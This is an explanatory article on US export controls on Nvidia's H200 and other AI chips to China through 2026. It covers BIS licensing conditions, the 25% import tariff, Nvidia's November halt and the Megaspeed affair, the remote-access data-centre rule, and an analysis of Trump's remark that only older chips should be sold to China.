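# Trump's remarks on selling China only older, less advanced chips, and Beijing's reply of November 2026

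## Background: US chip controls and the H200 arrangement

On 20 November 2026 the US president, Donald Trump, told reporters that he wanted American companies to sell China only "older chips", and that he would not mind if they sold it none. On 23 November Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, replied that Beijing had already made its position on US export controls clear. The exchange concerned processors used in AI data centres, particularly the H200, designed by the American company Nvidia. For most of 2026 the US government had been willing to license H200 sales to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% charge. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them.

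### What the chips do

Most AI data centres run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, often billions of them. To train a model, developers feed it text, images or other data and adjust the weights slightly after each batch, which can take months on thousands of chips. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computing per answer, but that computing is repeated for every request. Companies that are short of chips therefore train smaller models, or train them more slowly, and then struggle to meet demand for the models they have.

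A GPU's performance depends on memory speed and the speed of its links to other chips as well as on computing power, because it sits idle until the data it needs arrives. US regulators have limited each of the three at different times, and Nvidia has designed chips for China around whichever limit applied.

Nvidia releases its data-centre chips in generations. The Hopper generation includes the H100, the H200 and the H20, a weaker chip for China. Blackwell followed Hopper, and Rubin comes after Blackwell. The H200 is an older chip, and Nvidia has since sold better ones, but it is still powerful enough to train and run advanced models. The nearest equivalent from Nvidia's American rival AMD is the MI325X, and US rules treat the two chips alike.

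### Who grants a licence

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer for a stated use. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the US president the power to require licences for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, exercises that power. It writes the regulations, keeps the list of controlled goods and rules on applications together with other departments, usually State, Energy and Defense. Under the foreign-produced direct product rule, US controls also cover some goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, so a chip that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes for Nvidia needs American permission to go to China.

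An export license application's chances depend heavily on which review policy BIS applies. Under a "presumption of denial," BIS refuses unless the applicant can show a strong reason for an exception. Some lawyers regard that policy as "effectively barring" exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Under "case-by-case" review, BIS has no default answer and may still refuse.

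A president's remark or social media post therefore does not by itself authorize any exports. BIS has to change its review policy and then approve individual license applications. But BIS answers to the president, and it turned Trump's post about the H200 into a regulation in about five weeks.

### From the 2022 controls to the H20

The United States began to tighten limits on chip technology for China in 2018, at first mainly through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. BIS usually refuses these licences. The most prominent addition to the list was the telecoms company Huawei. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, describes the aim as preserving the American lead in advanced chips and AI and slowing China's development of competing capabilities, including military ones. Officials worried in particular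 about "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of putting commercial technology to military use.

In October 2022, under President Joe Biden, BIS moved from listing individual companies to restricting chip exports to all of China. The new controls covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with the chip-to-chip link speed reduced from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to the A800 and H800 by basing the limits on a chip's total computing power and its computing power relative to its area. A month later Nvidia announced the H20, a cut-down H100 with fewer processing cores but fast memory, better suited to inference than to training.

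Nvidia held about 95% of China's advanced chip market before US chip controls tightened, and China once accounted for 13% of the company's revenue, according to a Reuters report published by Aaj News, *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026).

Trump's second administration first tightened chip controls beyond Biden's and then loosened them. In April 2025 it halted H20 sales to China by requiring a licence for them. In July, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration told the company it could resume sales, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August BIS approved the H20 and a comparable AMD chip for sale on condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds. Within weeks, the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports and that a separate statute bars BIS from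 charging for licences, two problems that arose again with the H200.

### The announcement of December 2025

Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea on 30 October 2025. Afterwards he said that they had discussed semiconductors and that China would talk to Nvidia about buying chips, but he ruled out the newest generation, Blackwell. Evertiq's *Trump-Xi meeting leaves Nvidia Blackwell chips off the table* (2025) quotes him as saying, "We're not talking about the Blackwell."

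On 8 December 2025, Trump announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China and elsewhere. He added that 25% would go to the United States and that Xi had "responded positively". The offer excluded Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips (Fortune, 2025). The same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and other companies.

The announcement also changed the kind of chip on offer. Since 2022 Nvidia had been designing chips to fall just under BIS's limits. Trump dismissed these as "degraded" products that nobody wanted, in a post reproduced by TrumpDailyPosts (2025) as *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post 04:29 PM EST 12/08/25*. China would now get a full-strength chip that Americans also bought, though it was one generation behind.

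The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the matching regulation on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later. For the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, subject to conditions. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the agency, argued in its press release that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

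### How a licensed sale worked

The conditions are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Together with the tariff that Trump proclaimed the day after BIS issued the rule, they made for a long route from factory to customer:

1. Nvidia applied to BIS for a licence. It had to state the chip's computing power, memory and link speeds and power consumption, explain any change to those figures since launch, and report how many units it had shipped to customers in the United States.

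2. It certified that American buyers would not lose out. Exports to China must not delay any existing or new US order for its advanced chips, and must not take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for US users.

3. It showed that the sale fell within a volume cap. Total exports of the product to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of what the company had shipped for use in the United States since the product's launch. For every two H200s sold at home, in other words, it could send at most one to China.

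4. It vouched for the customer. The chips could not go to military or weapons users or to companies on the Entity List, and such parties could not use them remotely either. The buyer had to describe its physical security and how it screened its own clients. If it rented out computing power, Nvidia had to give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and seven other places, among them Russia, Iran and North Korea. Nvidia also had to verify that the buyer would not pass on models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.

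5. BIS and the other reviewing agencies decided. An application without the required certification, or a commitment to supply it before export, fell back under the presumption of denial.

6. Nvidia brought the chips from Taiwan into the United States and paid the 25% tariff. An independent American laboratory tested a sample from each shipment and certified that the chips were no more powerful than the application claimed.

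7. Nvidia exported the chips to the Chinese buyer, provided that the Chinese authorities let them in.

Because the cap was half of a chip's American sales, it would be zero for a chip that Nvidia made only for China. Read literally, BIS's cap therefore had the side effect of closing this route to new chips like the H20, leaving it open only to products with a real American market.

The customer checks depended heavily on information that the Chinese buyer supplied through the exporter, though BIS promised to "routinely confirm" the relevant parts. The ban on military users covered only firms that met BIS's own regulatory definition of a military end user. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of firms that it regards as Chinese military companies, and several firms on that list qualified for H200 licences.

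The laboratory's job under the rule was to confirm the chips' performance figures, so its test was only a limited security inspection, although the White House spoke of a "security review". The test kept Nvidia from shipping chips more powerful than BIS had approved. In May, Aaj News reported from Beijing that Chinese buyers were worried about tampering during the chips' stop in the United States, which the test did not address.

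### Why the money came in as an import tariff

The US government required H200s made in Taiwan to pass through the United States on their way to China so that it could collect its 25%. There was no commercial reason for the detour, and the government needed two legal instruments to force it.

BIS offered case-by-case review only for exports from the United States. Shipments to China from any other country still faced a presumption of denial, as the law firm Covington stressed in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Nvidia therefore could not realistically send the chips straight from Taiwan.

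Trump supplied the other on 14 January with Proclamation 11002, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It put a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips but exempted nearly all domestic uses: US data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, consumer and industrial uses, and the public sector. Chips passing through the US on their way to another country were not exempt. Trump also ruled out "drawback", the refund that importers can normally claim on goods they export again. Otherwise, Nvidia might have recovered most of the duty when it exported the chips.

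The BIS rule probably also kept importers from avoiding duty by having the chips tested in a foreign-trade zone, where goods can be held duty-free. The rule required the laboratory to do its testing in the "customs territory" of the United States, and customs law treats foreign-trade zones as outside that territory.

The body of the proclamation does not mention China. Its stated purpose is to reduce American dependence on foreign chips. The duty is a percentage of the goods' value at import, which may differ from the price the Chinese customer pays, though news reports usually described the government's share as 25% of Nvidia's revenue from the sales.

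A plain export tax would have been simpler, but the Constitution's Export Clause forbids any tax or duty on goods exported from any state. The Supreme Court has applied the clause strictly, striking down even taxes on shipping documents and on marine insurance for exported goods. The Export Control Reform Act also bars any fee "in connection with" a licence application. A tariff avoids both prohibitions on its face, because the importer pays it when the goods enter the US, under Section 232, a trade law that lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security.

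Whether it avoids them in substance is less clear, and the Congressional Research Service sets out both sides. Defenders can argue that the duty might also apply to some chips imported for American use, that chips made in the United States for China would escape it, and that courts have usually given presidents some latitude under Section 232. Critics can answer that the duty seems to fall almost entirely on chips bound for export, and that those chips enter the country only because BIS requires them to be tested there. A further exception, for charges that pay for a government service, helps little because a charge for testing or paperwork would not normally rise with the value of the goods.

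The critics' account fits the design better, because a tariff meant to reduce imports would not normally come with a rule requiring companies to import. But a court may never decide the question. A plaintiff must show an injury of its own, and the chipmakers that pay the duty have little reason to sue, because the government could refuse the licences if they won. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked for access to company records, not an end to the arrangement.

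### Approvals and the Beijing summit of May 2026

Licences came slowly, and deliveries even more slowly. On 24 February, David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

By May 2026, companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000 from Nvidia and AMD. Licensing data is normally confidential, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) later made the figures public. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the tables are dated 11 May 2026 and marked "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia had approval to sell 75,000 chips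 each to Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and smaller numbers to the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD. AMD had approval to sell 75,000 each to subsidiaries of Tencent and ByteDance, among others.

Four of these customers (Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD) were on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) gives their allotments, which add up to 272,000 chips, or about 31% of the total.

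Trump travelled to Beijing to meet Xi in the same week. Huang joined the trip at the last minute, which raised hopes of a breakthrough. The meeting led to no documented change in US approvals. The BIS tables predate the summit, and Reuters reported during it that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese firms but that none had received a chip. The remaining obstacle was Beijing's consent, and the summit produced no announcement of it.

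Trump and his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, gave different accounts of whether chips had come up. Greer said, "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting," and called the purchases a "sovereign decision" for China, as Hunnicutt (2026) reported. Trump told reporters on the flight home that the H200 "did come up" and that "something could happen on that", according to the Miami Herald. The two accounts are compatible if Greer meant American rules and Trump meant Chinese purchases, or if the conversation took place outside the formal session. Trump also said there had been no deliveries because China had chosen not to approve them, as it wanted to develop its own chips.

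Shipments began over the summer in small numbers. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). In August China let in chips for ByteDance and Tencent under its own import licences, granted case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By early November several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, according to Reuters sources cited in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). The American licences allowed a single customer up to 75,000.

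## How the licensed sales stopped: Nvidia's halt and the rule of 16 November

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia held its first earnings call since Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive. Colette Kress, the finance chief who had replaced him on an interim basis, told analysts that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products in the quarter ended 25 October. She added that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". Nvidia's revenue forecast for the next quarter included no such sales. Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it would be permanent, AsiaOne reported.

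Licensed sales to China made up about 2% of Nvidia's total revenue for the quarter, which Xinhua (2026) put at $115.8 billion in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. Nvidia's revenue had doubled in a year, almost entirely because of demand from elsewhere.

Kress spoke only about the present, but some outlets put her statement in the future tense, which made the decision sound firmer. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) says she announced that Nvidia "will stop selling" the H200 in China, and Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) also uses the future tense in Chinese.

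Nvidia's forecast of no data-centre revenue from China is weak evidence of a lasting exit. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company also forecast none in August, when it had just shipped its first H200s there. It then sold $2.4 billion in China. In November, unlike in August, shipments had stopped.

### A decision by the company

The US government had not withdrawn its permission when Nvidia chose to stop the sales (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026, a Bloomberg report; Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). The likely reasons lie partly in China and partly in Washington.

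Nvidia may have stopped because chips were piling up outside China. Earlier in November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. That number seems inconsistent with Kress's $2.4 billion, which would come to only $4,000 per chip, while an H200 sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of that stock as sales, or the estimate is too high. But even a much smaller backlog would be a good reason not to send more.

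US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the shipment that needed an American licence was already complete for the chips stored there. Halting new shipments would not by itself keep those chips out of the mainland if Beijing changed its mind.

The case for a political motive rests on timing. Huang had resigned five days before the call, and BIS had released a major new chip rule one day before. On the day of the call, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk, according to Technopolis News. Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, said that "national security dynamics" were causing major changes in its market. A board in that position might well give up 2% of revenue to end a trade that angered many in Washington.

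Both motives could have contributed, though Kress confirmed neither. Beijing's restrictions had been in place for months without stopping shipments altogether, which suggests that the events of November at least affected the timing.

### Huang's resignation and the Megaspeed investigation

Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. US intelligence officials suspected the executive of working for China. Huang and Beijing both dispute the allegation.

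Investigators already suspected that some of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had gone on to China. The Associated Press reporters Catalini and Rugaber, in *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP CABINET SPLIT*, put the company's reported purchases of advanced Nvidia chips at more than $4 billion. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

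Moving restricted chips from Singapore or Malaysia into China without a licence is smuggling, but keeping them in a Malaysian data centre and renting them to a Chinese company over the internet was generally legal under US law until November 2026. News coverage often confused the two. The licensed H200 sales were separate from both, since those chips went directly to Chinese buyers whom BIS had approved. The Megaspeed affair therefore gave no direct evidence that the H200 arrangement had failed, though it did cast doubt on how well Nvidia and BIS policed chips after sale.

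BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and later passed the case to the Justice Department. The two departments described part of the inquiry in a joint statement on 17 November, the day of the earnings call. According to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list the following month, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's then chief executive.

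The New York Times reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, abruptly stopped the investigation after Nvidia intervened. But a person familiar with the inquiry told the Associated Press that Nvidia had not intervened.

### Bessent, Lutnick and the Entity List

By November 2026 several departments wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List, but the Commerce Department, which leads the committee that makes additions, had not put it there. On 13 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US trade representative had favoured a listing "for months, but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Asked to explain the delay, he referred the question to Commerce. His remarks were a rare public rebuke of another cabinet member, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

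The more dramatic details come from unnamed officials. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Bessent challenged Lutnick at a White House meeting on 5 November, and that Lutnick replied he would "look into it". *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reported that the group went to the Oval Office that afternoon, where Trump telephoned Elon Musk for advice. Lutnick reportedly warned that restrictions would start a trade war with China, but Trump sided with the others and told them to go ahead. By the reporters' count, it was the third time that year he had approved action against suspected diversion, after May and August.

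That second article rests on six sources. Some had only been briefed on the discussions, and several of them plainly wanted Lutnick to lose. A Commerce spokesperson called the account of the confrontation "false". The broader claim of delay has better support, because Bessent made it on the record and Curi and Caputo found from the Federal Register that Commerce had added no company to the Entity List in more than a year.

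The two camps were arguing about enforcement, mostly in South-East Asia. In these accounts, neither Bessent nor his allies demand an end to licensed H200 sales. But Lutnick's reported worry about retaliation would apply to those sales too. According to Caputo and Curi, Huang had also persuaded both Lutnick and Trump that selling China less powerful chips served American security.

### Who wrote the rule, and when

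BIS released the remote access rule three days after Bessent's interview. The press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November. BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. It is an "interim final" rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. The comment period runs to 19 January 2027.

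In the release, BIS describes its own regulation as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy and security staff. This is very unusual, because BIS normally writes export regulations itself and the Treasury has at most a consulting role in Entity List decisions. The wording is the best documentary evidence that the dispute was real and that Lutnick's department had lost control of at least this part of the policy. Commerce may also have used it to disown a rule that it expected to cause trouble with industry or Beijing.

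### What the rule does about data centres

Before November, BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. It took that position in a 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy Blackwell chips could therefore rent them in another country, and the data centre needed no licence to serve it.

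The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mostly closes that route. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies from Macau or from a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so the rule covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company.

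The rule applies to these data centres "wherever located", although Johnson describes it as covering data centres in embargoed countries.

BIS measures a significant volume in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The threshold is a combined 12,000,000 TPP. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 and the threshold equals about 760 H200s. That is enough for a start-up or a university group but tiny for a large AI developer. It is about 1% of the number of H200s that BIS had licensed Alibaba to buy.

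BIS also wrote the rule to make the threshold hard to dodge. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, picks out these features:

- Data centres that share work over a network as a single system count together, so an operator cannot simply spread a Chinese customer across several sites.

- The requirement also applies after the original sale. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents a large volume to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change of use.

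- Putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove them from US control, however small their share of its value.

Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one face "future export restrictions". This is probably the most disruptive part of the rule, since it applies to chips that the operators bought lawfully. Morrison Foerster think some of BIS's assertions about the legality of these earlier arrangements are open to dispute.

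BIS will review applications case by case, with no presumption of denial, so none of this is an outright ban. How much Chinese companies lose will depend on how many licences the agency grants.

### Five more countries, and the chip foundries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers chips more likely to be smuggled through these countries than through most others. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS threatens import restrictions, further licence requirements and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

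A Malaysian operator that wants to buy 2,000 H200s and rent them to a Chinese AI company now has two licensing problems, one because it is in Malaysia and the other because of its customer. A similar operator in Japan would have only the second.

American companies are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter files certain reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence for the destination. The rule as written would still require it to have a licence to rent a large volume of computing power to a Chinese customer.

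The other main exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS argues these do not pose the same security threat. The exemption could be worth a lot to companies like ByteDance and Alibaba, whose main businesses depend on recommendations. It may also be hard to police, because a company can switch the same GPUs from recommending videos to training a language model.

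The rule also affects chips that Chinese companies design and have made at foundries abroad, often with separate firms doing the packaging and testing. Under existing rules, BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the manufacturer or packager can show otherwise. The new rule leaves fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer, or its parent company, is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips.

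The change is meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through shell companies elsewhere. Other manufacturers may also lose business. An article in the South Korean newspaper ETNews, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), reported worries about the effect on Samsung's foundry and on Korean packaging firms, which had used a fast track for approved packagers.

Finally, BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and no one enforced. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would replace the rule, but until November exporters were left unsure which parts still applied.

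### What the rule leaves alone

The summary of the rule does not mention the case-by-case review of H200 licences that the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in January. Read literally, the new data-centre requirement also covers data centres inside China, because it applies regardless of location. But it involves the same kind of review, so it should make little difference to a sale that already needed a licence. On paper, Nvidia could apply to sell H200s to Alibaba after 19 November much as it could before.

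The rule could even make the H200 more attractive to Chinese companies. Those that had rented newer chips abroad now risked losing access to them, while the United States still allowed approved purchases of the older H200. Whether the companies could buy it would depend on Nvidia and Beijing.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule on the day of its release. "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy," he said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Because he referred only to the most advanced chips, his statement does not rule out sales of the older H200.

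### The Megaspeed listing and Huang's return

On 23 November the Commerce Department moved against Megaspeed with an Entity List notice naming seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, most of them connected with Megaspeed. BIS will apply a presumption of denial to applications for licences to supply them. The notice cites a "significant risk" of diversion, but Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that it does not allege any diversion took place. ChinaTechNews identified one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba, an approved H200 customer, was not named.

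If the joint statement of 17 November is accurate, Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed about 17 months earlier. The listing therefore mattered mainly because it affected other suppliers and resellers and suggested that Commerce had given way.

Commerce posted the notice only hours after Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang as chief executive and director, according to ChinaTechNews in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The board said it was confident, based on input from senior US officials, that his return posed no national security risk. Trump called the decision "correct and proper". Kress went back to being only finance chief, and Jones stayed on as chair.

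Huang had long argued for selling to China, so his return removed one possible obstacle to new shipments. But Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026), which quotes the board's statement at length, contains nothing about resuming shipments. The board's export-control committee and Beijing's import restrictions both predated his return.

On 3 December Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee at a hearing on export controls. He conceded that smugglers had probably diverted computers containing Nvidia chips, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia’s chips have been improperly diverted* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing*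 (2026).

Senators of both parties were hostile. Some accused Huang of lying about Nvidia's sales in China, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also blamed the administration. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) shows her accusing Huang of putting profits ahead of national security and asking "why our government let him do that".

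## Trump's position: older chips or none

On Friday 20 November, two weeks before the Senate hearing, Trump gave his view of what Nvidia should sell to China at his first press conference since the midterm elections. He had returned from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, where he had met Xi the day before.

### The press conference of 20 November

PBS News reported in *What Trump addressed during his lengthy White House news conference* (2026) that the event took place in the White House briefing room. Chips were one of many subjects. CBS News covered the early part live in *Trump holds White House news conference after meeting Xi and Putin* (2026). Trump praised the trip, recounted a conversation with Vladimir Putin about Ukraine, complained about Canada and said he wanted to heavily tax American companies that had built data centres overseas. He also said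 that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI.

Chips came up in at least two of Trump's answers. The fullest account is a Reuters report, which AsiaOne published as *Trump says only older chips should be sold to China* (2026). A reporter asked Trump whether he was considering easing the bans on chip exports to China after his meeting with Xi. He replied, "We're talking about a very comprehensive deal with China," and gave no details.

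Trump was more specific in a later answer. "We want only older chips, and we don't mind if none go," he said. He added that China "makes chips too" and that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves".

Reuters paraphrased the first question and left out the one that prompted the later answer. Taiwan's Central News Agency, in a report carried by TVBS as *川普：美國只想賣中國較舊款晶片 正洽談全面協議* (2026), gives the same two answers in the same order and also omits the later question. Trump may have been responding to a question about the H200, Nvidia's halt three days earlier or chips in general, and "only older" would mean something slightly different in each case. It would be a refusal if the question was about Blackwell, but closer to a defence of the licences if it was about the halt.

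The order of Trump's answers also affects how they read. When asked directly about easing the controls, he said neither yes nor no, but he mentioned a deal, which left open the possibility that chips were part of it. He named a limit only afterwards. Both news agencies led with the limit and put the deal second, and The News International's *Trump says only older US chips should go to China* (2026) quotes the answers in the same reversed order. A reader could easily conclude that Trump had first laid down a rule and then mentioned separate trade talks, when he had raised the deal in reply to a question about chips. That reply does not establish, however, that the two governments were negotiating over chips.

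### Whether the parts fit together

In his later answer, Trump accepted selling China only "older" chips, said he would not mind selling none, and gave as a reason that China will make chips itself if Americans do not sell them. The first two positions are compatible, because selling nothing also keeps newer chips off the market. The reason is harder to reconcile with either position.

If refusing to sell chips to China leads it to build its own, and if that is bad for the United States, then Trump should be concerned when no American chips go there. He presumably thought the point mattered, since he introduced it with "You have to understand". It resembles the argument for selling that Huang reportedly made to him.

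The same reason would also justify selling Blackwell. If withholding the H200 leads Chinese companies to build a substitute, withholding Blackwell should too. To justify selling only the H200, Trump needs a further premise, that China can make the older kind of chip but not the best kind. He supplied it three days later in a CNBC interview, which ChinaTechNews transcribed in *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026). He said that Blackwell and other very advanced chips "can't be copied". He also said he used to hear that the lead was ten years, but that it might be "2, 3, 4 years".

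With that premise added, the most coherent reading is that the United States should sell enough older chips to keep Chinese customers buying American products, while holding back the best ones. Trump's wording supports this. He said "we want" older chips to go, which goes beyond tolerating the sales, and he said "only older" twice. His warning about Chinese production comes directly after the second "only older", where it serves as a reason to sell China any chips at all.

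Trump's remark that "we don't mind if none go" weakens this reading, because a president who thought it important to hold the Chinese market would mind losing it. So does his explanation in May that H200s had not been delivered because China preferred to develop its own chips. If he was right, China was building its own chips while American ones were on offer, so an American refusal to sell could not have been the main reason it did so.

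Trump's indifference makes more sense if "They'll make them themselves" is read as a reassurance instead of a warning. On this reading, the United States gives little away by selling China chips that it can already make, and loses little by not selling them. Trump came close to saying this on 23 November. According to *Трамп допустил продажу Китаю чипов Blackwell производства Nvidia* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, he said that China now had its own version of the H200. On CNBC the same day he described the H200 and older chips as "sort of semi-obsolete" and added, "Not even a big market for it."

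This second reading makes the whole answer consistent, but it undermines the argument about holding the market, because Nvidia cannot hold much of a market with a chip that China already makes and few customers want. Trump's remark about the size of the market is also doubtful. Nvidia's sales in China in the quarter to October show that Chinese companies wanted the chips, and Beijing's import restrictions were a major reason they did not buy more.

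The News International treats the remark more as a warning, paraphrasing Trump as saying that a complete block could push Beijing to accelerate its own production. But the words Reuters quoted don't mention speed. Trump said only that China would make the chips, which could be true even if a block didn't change the pace.

The first reading is probably the better guide to policy, because it matches the licensing rule that BIS had applied since January. But there is no good reason to dismiss Trump's indifference as a slip. Taken together, his remarks set a firm limit on how advanced the chips can be and show a mild preference for selling chips below it. He is therefore unlikely to offer Beijing much to restart sales, or to press Nvidia to resume them.

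The indifference also had no immediate downside for Trump, since no licensed chips were being shipped. His remarks do not make the reason for it clear. It may have been a bargaining posture, since a seller who does not need the sale is in a stronger position. It may equally have been aimed at Washington, where Huang's resignation and the Megaspeed affair had made chip sales to China awkward to defend that week.

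### A new limit or a restatement

Trump had been withholding Nvidia's best chips from China for more than a year, but he had not always used age to decide which chips to allow. On 11 August 2025, while defending the revenue-sharing deal on the H20, he called the chip obsolete. He also said he might allow a version of Blackwell with 30% to 50% less performance. That version would have been weaker than the full Blackwell but no older, so a policy of selling only older chips, taken literally, would rule it out.

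By the end of October 2025, Trump was talking about how new the chips were. *President Trump Speaks to Reporters on Board Air Force One* (2025), a transcript published by Senate Democrats, gives the fuller version of his remark that he and Xi were not discussing Blackwell. He said the chip "just came out yesterday", though Nvidia had announced it in March 2024. He was relaxed about other chips, saying "a lot of the chips, and that's good for us". Greer added that the United States had already sent China many advanced chips and that Nvidia would talk to the Chinese about what was possible.

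The H200 announcement of December 2025 completed the change. The official offer was now an older chip at full performance, and BIS wrote it into its January rule. When Trump said "only older" in November 2026, he was describing a limit that had been in force for ten months. The statement was news mainly because a reporter had just asked whether he would relax the controls, and because the rule on overseas data centres four days earlier had raised the possibility that he was about to tighten them further.

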